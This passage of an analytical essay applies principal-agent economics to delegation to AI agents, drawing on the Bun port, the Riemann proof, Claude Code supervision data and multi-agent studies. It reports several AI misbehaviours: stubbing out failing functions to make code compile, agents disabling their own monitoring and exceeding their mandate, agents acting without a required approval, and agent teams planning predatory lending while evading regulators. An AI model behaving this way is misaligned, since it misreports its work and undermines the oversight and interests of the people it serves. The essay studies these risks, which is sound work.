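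An airbag meets only this last condition, since no one chooses when it opens and no one can stop it. The driver loses no control to it, because she has no time to choose, and if she survives, she keeps all her later choices.

Lack of time matters more as tasks get larger. Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions, of which a person cares about 20, and she can make 100 a day. Alone, she needs ten days, so she makes an average of 2 decisions a day that matter to her. If a machine makes the other 980 as she would have wanted, she can make 100 a day that matter to her, across five projects. Her control has risen fiftyfold, though her share of the decisions has fallen to 2 per cent. This gain depends on the other 980 turning out as she would have wanted, and in a large enough project she can't check them.

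### The port of Bun

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude port the whole program to Rust in 11 days, as he recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, Sumner's employer.

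Sumner chose the language and decided to convert everything at once, keeping the new code close to the old so that his team could maintain it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at the same time, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Two more copies checked each change for faults.

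Claude therefore chose nearly all the lines and made most of the judgements about whether a line was right. The port added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second, without sleep, would take 280 hours, which is more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner read many of them, watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he wanted all the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He merged the port once Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, passed on every platform.

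The outcome mostly followed his choice. Sumner counts 19 things that broke, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder value of 64 that Claude had left in the code. No person had chosen that value, and the tests did not catch the problem. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit.

Sumner could have dropped the port at any time before merging, and he kept the merge separate from the release. The greatest gain is on the last condition. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, and says they would never have done it. He works for the company that sells Claude, so his estimate deserves some caution. But even if it is ten times too high, the port took 11 days instead of nearly four months of one engineer's work. It would have cost about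 $165,000 at list prices, so only people with that kind of budget have this option.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He had planned to work on the problem since his student days. He saw that two different ideas worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the search towards a setting where the same combination might prove the hypothesis. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there. For example, the proof links many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain, and Claude suggested how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says he has little mastery of that part of the mathematics.

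He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written checking programs accepted it the next day. By the day after that, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Mathematicians were still working out why the hypothesis is true after computers had established that it is.

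| Choice | Port of Bun | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sumner | Alpöge |
| Overall approach | Sumner, after discussing it with Claude | Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Detailed steps | Claude | Claude, increasingly |
| Test of success | Bun's existing tests | A fixed statement, checked in Lean |
| Whether and when to publish | Sumner | Alpöge, with Anthropic's leadership |

The approach mattered differently in the two cases, although the columns look alike. Sumner's plan described a translation that his team could in principle have done by hand. Alpöge's plan led him to a point where he couldn't have continued alone, so one may ask how much of the result was his. Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section of *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* to this question.

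One way to answer it is to take his choices away and see what changes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to attack the hypothesis and had failed to resolve it, but had produced a related result as an "unintended byproduct". This suggests Alpöge's ideas made a difference in the autumn, though the model may also have improved in the meantime.

Both projects had an unusually good test of success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Sumner and Alpöge could leave the steps to Claude because a computer would reject most wrong ones. Someone who asks for a good school policy has no such test, so the result can drift from what she wanted without her noticing, which is one source of agency loss.

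### How people supervise coding agents

Sumner and Alpöge are not typical users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An automatic classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. These shares don't measure whether users made more decisions than they would have without the agent, and they count trivial and crucial decisions equally.

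In the same study, software professionals reached a verified success, such as passing tests, in 34 per cent of sessions that produced code, and people in other occupations did so in 29 per cent. Many people in the second group presumably could not have written the code themselves. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Novices at a task reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 per cent. Claude also took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with 5 from a novice. The researchers compared sessions of similar kind and value, but they didn't assign expertise at random, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

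By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can switch this off, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users do both more often. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns (the work that follows one instruction) to around 9 per cent.

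Anthropic reads this as a change of method, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but it falls far short of replacing the approvals users gave up. Anthropic's later study found an average of about ten actions per instruction. At that average, someone who approves each action makes ten decisions per instruction, while someone who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9 per cent of turns makes one decision for roughly every 110 actions.

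The approvals may not have mattered much, however. A person who clicks "yes" every time gives the machine no information, although she can still refuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that need a human's consent. One well-timed interruption could affect the outcome more than a hundred such clicks would. The figures also come from comparing newer accounts with older ones, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more attentive from the start.

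Claude Code also returns some decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. This gives the user a real choice, but the agent selects which choices reach her. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, a computer that informs the human only if it decides to is at level 9 of 10.

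Anthropic looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, which are harder to supervise. Claude itself made these classifications, mostly without seeing what happened before or after each action.

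### Whether people and machines do better together

A person can keep control over a result and make it worse by using that control. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

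Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the two together 69. People who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

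These experiments predate AI agents that can work for hours. The pattern may still hold, and if it does, giving humans the final say will reduce accuracy more as AI systems overtake people at more tasks. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so this doesn't show that intervening less helped. In the larger study of sessions, users who knew more about the task succeeded more often, which suggests that people now contribute mostly by knowing what to ask for and recognising when they haven't got it. Neither study compared people and AI working together with AI working alone.

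*Beyond Task Performance* (2025) varied the level of automation in a task that people and a robot performed together. Errors fell with each increase in automation, but the participants' sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing what happened, was highest at the two middle levels and lower at both extremes. Felt control can differ from actual control. Still, a designer who tuned this robot for accuracy alone would have picked the top level, where people felt less in control than at the middle levels.

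## Delegating to an agent more capable than oneself

Someone who gives a task to a machine because the machine is better at it often can't judge how well the machine did. Economists have studied this problem among people since the 1970s. They call the party that delegates the task the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent may know things about the task that the principal doesn't (hidden information) and may act while the principal isn't watching (hidden action). A surgical patient faces both problems, because he can't tell whether he needs the operation and is asleep while the surgeon performs it.

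In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of delegation into what the principal spends on watching the agent (monitoring cost), what the agent spends on making itself trustworthy (bonding cost), and what the principal still loses despite both (residual loss). Suppose a firm lets an AI agent choose its suppliers. An agent that used its abilities wholly for the firm would save it $100,000 a year. The firm pays $5,000 for audits, and the agent's vendor spends $3,000 on logs and guarantees. The agent still favours suppliers whose catalogues it can read easily, so it saves only $90,000. Agency costs total $18,000, including an agency loss of $10,000, which is the shortfall in savings.

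The firm should still delegate if its own buyers would have saved $40,000. A more capable agent might save $250,000 out of a possible $300,000. The agency loss would then be $50,000, five times as large, but the firm would be much better off. Agency loss is the gap between the result and what the agent could have done for the principal, whereas the decision to delegate depends on what she could have done without the agent.

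### Why principals rubber-stamp

Principals often don't overrule an agent even when they have the right to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does.

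In the model, a manager and a subordinate investigate several projects that look identical beforehand. At least one would be a disaster. The manager has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. The manager's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their interests agree.

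If the manager knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, choosing blindly could bring on the disaster and rejecting everything would earn her nothing, so she does best to approve whatever the subordinate suggests. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

The subordinate has real authority in the cases that the second term covers. Approving the subordinate's choice blindly is rational in those cases only because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project does the manager no harm on average. A manager who can't rule out that the favourite is the disastrous project doesn't have this reason to approve it.

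Giving up the formal right can pay because an informed manager overrules the subordinate, which wastes some of its work and gives it less reason to investigate. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the manager. There is an 80 per cent chance that the same project suits them both best, and otherwise the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to her. (Her effort costs 100E². The subordinate values its favourite at 90 and its effort costs 50e².)

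| | Manager keeps the formal right | Manager gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the payoffs | 22% | 8% |
| Subordinate knows the payoffs | 70% | 84% |
| Manager's own choice decides | 22% | 1% |
| Subordinate's choice decides | 55% | 84% |
| Manager's payoff, after her effort | 61 | 68 |

The manager gains 7 points by delegating and loses nearly all her control. She also knows less, because she has less reason to investigate a decision she can't make, and her skill may weaken from lack of practice. The gain depends on how likely it is that one project suits both her and the agent. If that chance were only 30 per cent, she would earn 33 points by keeping the right to decide and 27 by giving it away.

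A busy manager loses real authority even if she keeps all her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm of optimal size always has overloaded managers, because overload makes a manager's promise not to interfere believable. Nobody would believe the same promise from a manager with time to spare. Urgency also reduces a manager's real authority. If a product will be obsolete in a few months, every week of checking uses up a large part of its earning life, so the manager checks briefly, or not at all if α is high enough. An AI system that produces proposals faster than anyone can read them creates both overload and urgency.

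Many experienced users of Claude Code have stopped approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation: the agent goes ahead without permission, and the principal can stop it at a cost. If stopping the agent costs the principal 30, she will step in to prevent a loss of 100 but not a loss of 10. Ten separate losses of 10 will therefore get through, even though they add up to 100.

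### When the agent writes the list of options

An agent can also gain real authority by choosing what the principal sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) points out that this can happen when an AI system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still approve every decision. Suppose 96 people apply for a job and a system shortlists three. The system supplies 5 of the 6.6 bits of information needed to pick one applicant from 96. The manager who signs the contract supplies the other 1.6, or none if she always takes the top name. If the system ranks applicants by criteria that she chose and can check, more of those 5 bits come from her.

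Those criteria may come from the vendor. Park compared an open-weight model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor fine-tunes a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The test used 20 scenarios with two options each and varied the context to see whether the model would change its recommendation. After the training, the model was much less able to change it, even when the context gave a legitimate reason. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a separate ranking task, the training changed which stakeholders the model favoured but did not make it neutral.

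Some of this rigidity is surely desirable, since a system that a manager could persuade to be dishonest would be worse for nearly everyone. Park accepts that safety and flexibility compete. But a firm can't retrain a vendor's model the way it can rewrite an employee's targets, so part of the control that the manager loses goes to people at another company.

### How much bias a principal should accept

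*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works this out for an investor and a financial adviser.

The right action, x, could be any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The investor's loss is the square of the distance between x and the action taken. The adviser knows x but prefers x + b, perhaps because he earns a commission on whatever she invests. If she decides without any information, her best choice is ½, and her average loss is

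∫₀¹ (½ − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If she delegates, the adviser chooses x + b every time, so she loses b². Delegation is therefore better when b is below 1/√12, or about 0.289.

She could also keep the decision and ask for advice. The adviser would overstate x by b if she believed every word, so only vague statements are credible. When b is 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether x is above or below 0.3. Once b reaches 0.25, he can't credibly tell her anything. Alternatively, she can delegate but forbid any action above 1 − b.

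| Agent's bias (b) | Loss if she decides uninformed | Loss if she decides on advice | Loss if she delegates freely | Loss if she delegates with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Free delegation gives the principal a higher payoff than deciding uninformed when the agent's bias, b, is below 0.289, and a lower payoff when b is above 0.289. Her control falls by the same amount either way, because the agent picks the action whatever its bias. An investor who delegates to a nearly honest adviser gives up as much control as one who delegates to a crooked adviser, but ends up much better off. Above the threshold, the principal would lose both control and payoff, so she would delegate freely only if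 she had misjudged the bias.

A ceiling lets her keep part of the control. It sets the action whenever the adviser would like to go above it, which happens in a fraction 2b of cases, where b is the adviser's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling sets the action in one case in five, and with a bias of 0.4, it does so in four in five. At 0.5 it sets the action in every case, so delegating gives the same result as choosing ½ herself.

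The largest bias the principal should accept rises in proportion to her uncertainty about x. If she knows x to within a range of 0.2, she should refuse any agent with a bias above 0.058. If x could lie anywhere in a range of 10, she should accept a bias of up to 2.9. People therefore have good reason to tolerate the most misalignment in the tasks they understand least, where they are also least able to detect it.

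That is a problem because the calculation assumes that the principal knows b. When she doesn't, her expected loss from delegating is the average of b², and a small chance of a very large bias can account for most of it. Suppose an AI agent has a 90 per cent chance of a bias of 0.05 and a 10 per cent chance of a bias of 1. The average bias is 0.145, well below the threshold, but the expected loss from delegating is 0.102, which is worse than deciding uninformed. A ceiling of 0.95 cuts that loss to 0.031. It barely affects the slightly biased agent but reduces the loss from the badly biased one from 1 to 0.286.

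*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested whether people delegate in this way. In its laboratory game, a manager and a worker faced one of four situations, and only the worker knew which. In each of three situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project was the worker's worst. The manager could hear a message from the worker and then decide, or let the worker decide, with or without ruling out some projects. If the two agree 60 per cent of the time, the manager can expect 60 points from giving the worker a free choice and 70 from ruling out the project the worker would misuse, even though that project is best for both of them one time in five.

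Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when interests were less aligned. But whether managers delegated at all showed no clear relation to alignment, and they often kept the decision and relied on workers' messages. Keeping the decision was less of a mistake than Dessein's result might suggest, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly when interests differed. His result also may not hold when the conflict depends on something only the agent knows. This seems to describe an AI system that does what people want in ordinary cases but not in a few cases that people can't recognise.

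Biased advice can hurt trusting listeners more when other listeners are wary. In Ottaviani's model, a fraction p of investors are wary and the rest follow the recommendation literally. An adviser who can't tell them apart recommends x + b/(1 − p), where x is the investor's ideal choice and b is the adviser's bias. Wary investors subtract the exaggeration and get exactly what they want. With b at 0.1 and half the investors wary, a trusting investor loses 0.04, four times what she would lose if everyone were trusting. An AI assistant that slanted its advice to millions of people could have the same effect, exaggerating more because some users are cautious and so doing more harm to those who aren't.

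### Accuracy, values and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who is unsure about both the agent's values and its abilities. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

Their simplest example shows the effect of accuracy alone. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the principal thinks each equally likely. One bet pays 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and another does the reverse, so she expects to earn 0 on average if she decides alone. The agent shares her values but has better information. It gives state *a* a probability of 0.8 when *a* is the true state, and state *b* a probability of 0.9 when *b* is. It is never certain, but it always picks the winning bet, so delegating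 earns her 1.

Suppose the agent receives a secret commission of 0.2 whenever it chooses the bet on state *a*. In state *b* it expects to lose 0.8 on that bet and to gain 0.8 on the other, so the commission is too small to change its choice, and the principal still earns 1. But if the bet on state *a* stakes only 0.1 and the alternative is a sure payment of 0.05, the commission is large enough that the agent takes the bet in both states. The principal then averages 0, although she would have earned 0.05 by choosing for herself.

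This is why delegating every decision is much more demanding than delegating some. A difference in values that doesn't affect one choice will change another, and someone who delegates all her decisions will face both. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible actions is rich enough and the agent knows its own beliefs and values, a principal should be willing to delegate everything only if, whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent does too. When the principal and agent already have the same values, this condition is what the paper calls total trust, which means that if she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t.

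Delegating a single kind of decision needs much less. In another of their examples, the agent's rain forecasts are far too cautious. It gives rain a 60 per cent chance when rain is certain and a 40 per cent chance when it is certain to stay dry. The principal, who knows only that the chance is even, can buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.5 she would break even on average by deciding alone, but the agent buys only when it will rain and so earns her 0.25 on average. At a price of 0.9 the agent refuses the bet even when rain is certain, but she wouldn't have bought it either, so she loses nothing by delegating.

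Delegating to a better-informed agent can still be slightly worse than deciding for oneself. Suppose a closed box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On her own, the principal would always open it, for an average of 2. An agent who can rule out one of the two values the box does not contain would earn her 2.33 if it shared her values. But the agent's own payoff from opening is randomly 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so it opens some boxes it should leave shut and leaves shut some it should open. Her average is then 1.92, because the agent's information adds 0.33 but the difference in values subtracts 0.42, which is the agency loss.

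An agent's reach affects which problems come up. Suppose Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and opens only those that don't lose money. If she faces one of the three at random, she averages 0.67. Bob knows no more than she does and wants the same things, but he can also reach boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If he faces one of the five at random, he averages 1.9 for her, so she would gain from hiring him for any fee below 1.23. But wider reach also exposes her to new harms. If Bob could also reach a box that paid him and cost Alice 20, and he opened it, her average would fall to −1.75.

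AI systems will often face situations and have options that a person working alone would not. Herrmann and colleagues give the examples of high-stakes automated negotiations and sophisticated manipulation techniques. They suggest that people could learn by trial which decisions to trust to which agents, but they note that this works less well as the stakes rise. Their test also measures only what decisions are worth to the principal, so a loss of control counts only if she values control itself. She could therefore pass the test for one kind of decision after another and end up deciding very little.

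### Where the comparison with employees fails

The absence of pay is a smaller difference between AI systems and human agents than it looks. Many principal-agent theories rely on bonuses, which won't motivate an AI system that has no use for money, though the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose might give it a use for money. But the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's basic model doesn't respond to pay either. It responds to the prospect of being overruled, and the case for giving up formal authority depends on this response.

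An AI system may search just as hard whether or not anyone overrules it, in which case one of the best arguments for giving up authority over people doesn't apply to it. If both parties' efforts stay the same, a manager who keeps the formal right earns E × e × (1 − α) × B more than one who gives it away, and this difference is never negative. In the earlier table, if the subordinate knew the payoffs 84 per cent of the time either way, a manager who kept the right would earn 70 instead of 68, and her own choice would decide 16 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

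Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This could apply to an AI agent that learns to anticipate the principal and shapes its proposals to get them approved. An AI system may not be indifferent to approval, particularly if approval was part of its training.

A more serious difference is that a manager who doubts one expert can ask another, but two copies of a model may share the same blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, 1 per cent of faults get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5 per cent get past both, and adding more copies won't bring the figure below 5. Consulting more agents doesn't remove a shared bias either. Averaging the choices of n agents reduces the loss from b² + v to b² + v/n, where b is the shared bias and v is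 the average squared size of their independent errors.

Principal-agent theory usually attributes bad results to an agent's conflicting interest, such as an adviser's commission. AI agents can also go wrong without such a conflict. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine coding instructions as permission to do more than their users meant. An agent that misreads its instructions is not acting for private benefit, so the principal cannot fix the error by offering a better reward. Clearer instructions can help, but only with misreadings the principal foresees.

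Longer tasks increase the risk that an agent will exceed its mandate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its mandate with each action, it has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a 10-action task and about a 63 per cent chance in a 1,000-action task, without counting any work it passes to other agents.

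Limits on what an agent may do help with all of these problems, because they apply whether the agent is greedy, mistaken or overzealous. Ottaviani's investor could set a ceiling because she knew that the right action lay between 0 and 1 and that the adviser would aim too high. A principal who delegates because she doesn't understand the task may not know which actions are dangerous, so she may forbid actions she needs and allow harmful ones.

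## What is lost along chains of subagents

An agent with a large task often splits it among other agents, called subagents, which may split their parts again. The two-party relationship between principal and agent that economists study then becomes nested, and each agent in the middle works for the one above it and acts as principal to the one below. The person at the top writes one instruction and reads one report. Agents write all the instructions in between, and the person rarely sees them.

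*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) finds hidden information and hidden action between an orchestrator (the agent that hands out the work) and its subagents. The person therefore depends on the orchestrator's report, which depends on reports from its subagents.

Splitting the work can still help, because a single agent has to keep everything it has read in its context, the text it can take into account at one time, and may use that context poorly as it grows. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that messages between agents can never carry more information than the full context they are drawn from, but that a team can still do better once a single agent starts to use its context poorly.

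### What a handoff drops

Instructions can become incomplete or inaccurate as they pass down a chain, even if every agent does exactly what it is told. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) simulated a client who instructs a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. It tested eight decisions based on four invented clients. When the manager's instructions left out the client's liabilities, the AI system twice chose an option that broke the client's cash requirements. When the instructions misstated how much weight to give the client's interests relative to the manager's, four choices changed. The AI system optimised faithfully each time, so better optimisation would not have helped.

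A requirement can also stay in the instructions but no longer be presented as mandatory. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a summary cannot go to a vendor until a security review has approved it. The handoff note still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

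When the notes carried such requirements unchanged, the receiving agents never chose a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97 per cent of the notes no longer made the requirement binding, and agents chose a forbidden action in 32 per cent of cases. The researchers decided how each type of note would distort the requirement, and their rules let the receiving agent proceed when a note reduced the requirement to a caveat. The figures therefore show how much harm a weakened note can do, but not how often agents write one.

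With one set of damaged handoff notes, agents chose a forbidden action 81 per cent of the time. Adding the name of the missing approval reduced this only to 73 per cent, but labelling the task as one that had to stop reduced it to zero. The agents' main problem was not knowing that they had to stop without the approval. In another test, telling the receiving agent to check its authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85 per cent to 2 per cent, although 95 per cent of the notes were still damaged. A person who saw only the final action would not have known that the handoffs were failing.

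Information also disappears on the way up the chain. In a case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator sent a subagent to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth, but the site's robots policy blocked it. Unless the subagent reports this, the orchestrator cannot tell whether the page was blocked or the figure does not exist. If each of three levels passes on bad news nine times in ten, the person hears about a fault at the bottom 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

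### The zone of indifference

In a human organisation, somebody along the chain may ask why a requirement has vanished. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the "zone of indifference", a concept from organisation theory, to explain why AI agents might not. The zone is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set its limits, and a model complies with any request that doesn't trigger a refusal.

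A wide zone does little harm when a person gives the order and sees the result. In a chain, agent A can misread the person slightly, and B can carry out A's version and pass part of it to C. Neither B nor C has a reason to object, because nothing they receive looks forbidden. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, where each agent can look compliant even though the constraint no longer governs the action that matters.

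Responsibility also spreads out along the chain. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that several models became more willing to go along with harmful requests when they could delegate the work, though one model mostly filtered them out.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to send back up the chain. That would narrow the zone, but every question takes time, and an agent that asks about every request is of little use.

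### Where the loss comes from

In a chain of subagents, the person may know that the result is poor without knowing which agent is to blame, or whether any single agent is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) attributes agency loss to five sources and measures it against the mandate, the record of what the principal authorised. For example, if a researcher asks an assistant to arrange a conference trip with a cheap, refundable flight that arrives the evening before her talk, the mandate records those requirements.

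| Source of loss | What goes wrong | On the researcher's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An agent turns the instruction into the wrong goals | "Cheap" survives and "refundable" does not |
| Authority | An agent misjudges what it may do | The booking agent wrongly believes it may not reserve a seat, and the fare goes up |
| Information | The principal cannot see what happened | The search agent could not open one airline's site and does not mention it |
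| Coordination | Agents duplicate or contradict each other's work | Two agents book hotels for different nights |
| Adaptation | An agent learns the wrong lesson from experience | The assistant has learned to prefer late flights because nobody complained about the last one |

Ferreira classifies the losses but does not add them up, because they overlap. If "refundable" disappears from the instructions and no report mentions the omission, the lost refund falls under both the mandate and information categories. The scheme is theoretical and has no data on the size of each source. It still helps in choosing a remedy, since tighter permissions will not restore a missing word, nor will a better-worded instruction stop two agents from booking two hotels.

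### How losses compound

Suppose a task passes through ten links, and each preserves the person's intent with probability 0.95. The chance that all ten preserve it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This assumes that every link is equally reliable, that failures are independent, that no agent repairs an earlier mistake, and that the intent either survives whole or is lost. The result is sensitive to the reliability of each link. At 0.99 per link, the intent survives ten links 90 per cent of the time. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) therefore treats how accurately each agent copies a message as the main thing to measure in long relays.

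*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) argues against treating a misdirected subagent as a total loss, since it usually still returns something usable. That seems right, so 0.60 is the chance that nothing went wrong, not the share of the value that reaches the person.

A user's control over a chain of subagents can fall much faster than the chance of a correct result. Suppose her intent is a single yes or no, and each link reverses it one time in twenty. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models each link as multiplying the strength of the signal by a fixed factor, here 0.9. After ten links, the result matches her intent 67 per cent of the time, which is higher than the 60 per cent chance of no reversals because two reversals cancel. But a coin toss would match it 50 per cent of the time, and her control has dropped from 0.71 bits after one link to 0.09 bits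 after ten. No agent gains the control she loses if the reversals are accidents, but agents do gain it if they fill gaps in her instructions according to their own preferences.

The second calculation is about bias. In the earlier model of advice, the principal's loss was the square of the distance between the right action and the one taken. Suppose each of ten agents shifts the action it was told to take by 0.02. If all the shifts are in the same direction, they add up to 0.2, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, most cancel, and the average loss is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004.

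In that model, a principal who decided without any information lost 0.083. She would lose more with fifteen agents who shared a bias of 0.02 ((15 × 0.02)² = 0.09), although each of them alone would be an excellent adviser. If their biases were independent, she could use over 200 agents before losing that much.

Independence between agents has opposite effects in the two calculations. If the same 5 per cent of tasks confuse every agent, ten links preserve the intent 95 per cent of the time instead of 60, because the failures coincide. In the second calculation, shared biases make the loss ten times larger. A chain of copies of one model may therefore fail less often than the first formula predicts but still drift further than a chain of different models would.

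### One agent against a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026) provides the best direct comparison. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the behaviour guidelines that Anthropic publishes for its models.

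In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so real companies had already given in to each temptation. The other two were programming tasks: in one, the agents built a news recommender that could win more views by promoting misinformation. In the other, they wrote a policy for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

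The teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals but lower on ethics, which here means adherence to the guidelines. For proposals by Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. A language model graded the proposals. Human raters who scored 74 of them also rated the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

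Shen and colleagues describe a regional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically, with a compliance plan to minimise regulators' scrutiny. The team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

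The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did those jobs without considering the proposal as a whole, while a single agent was given the whole problem. When some agents did raise ethical concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

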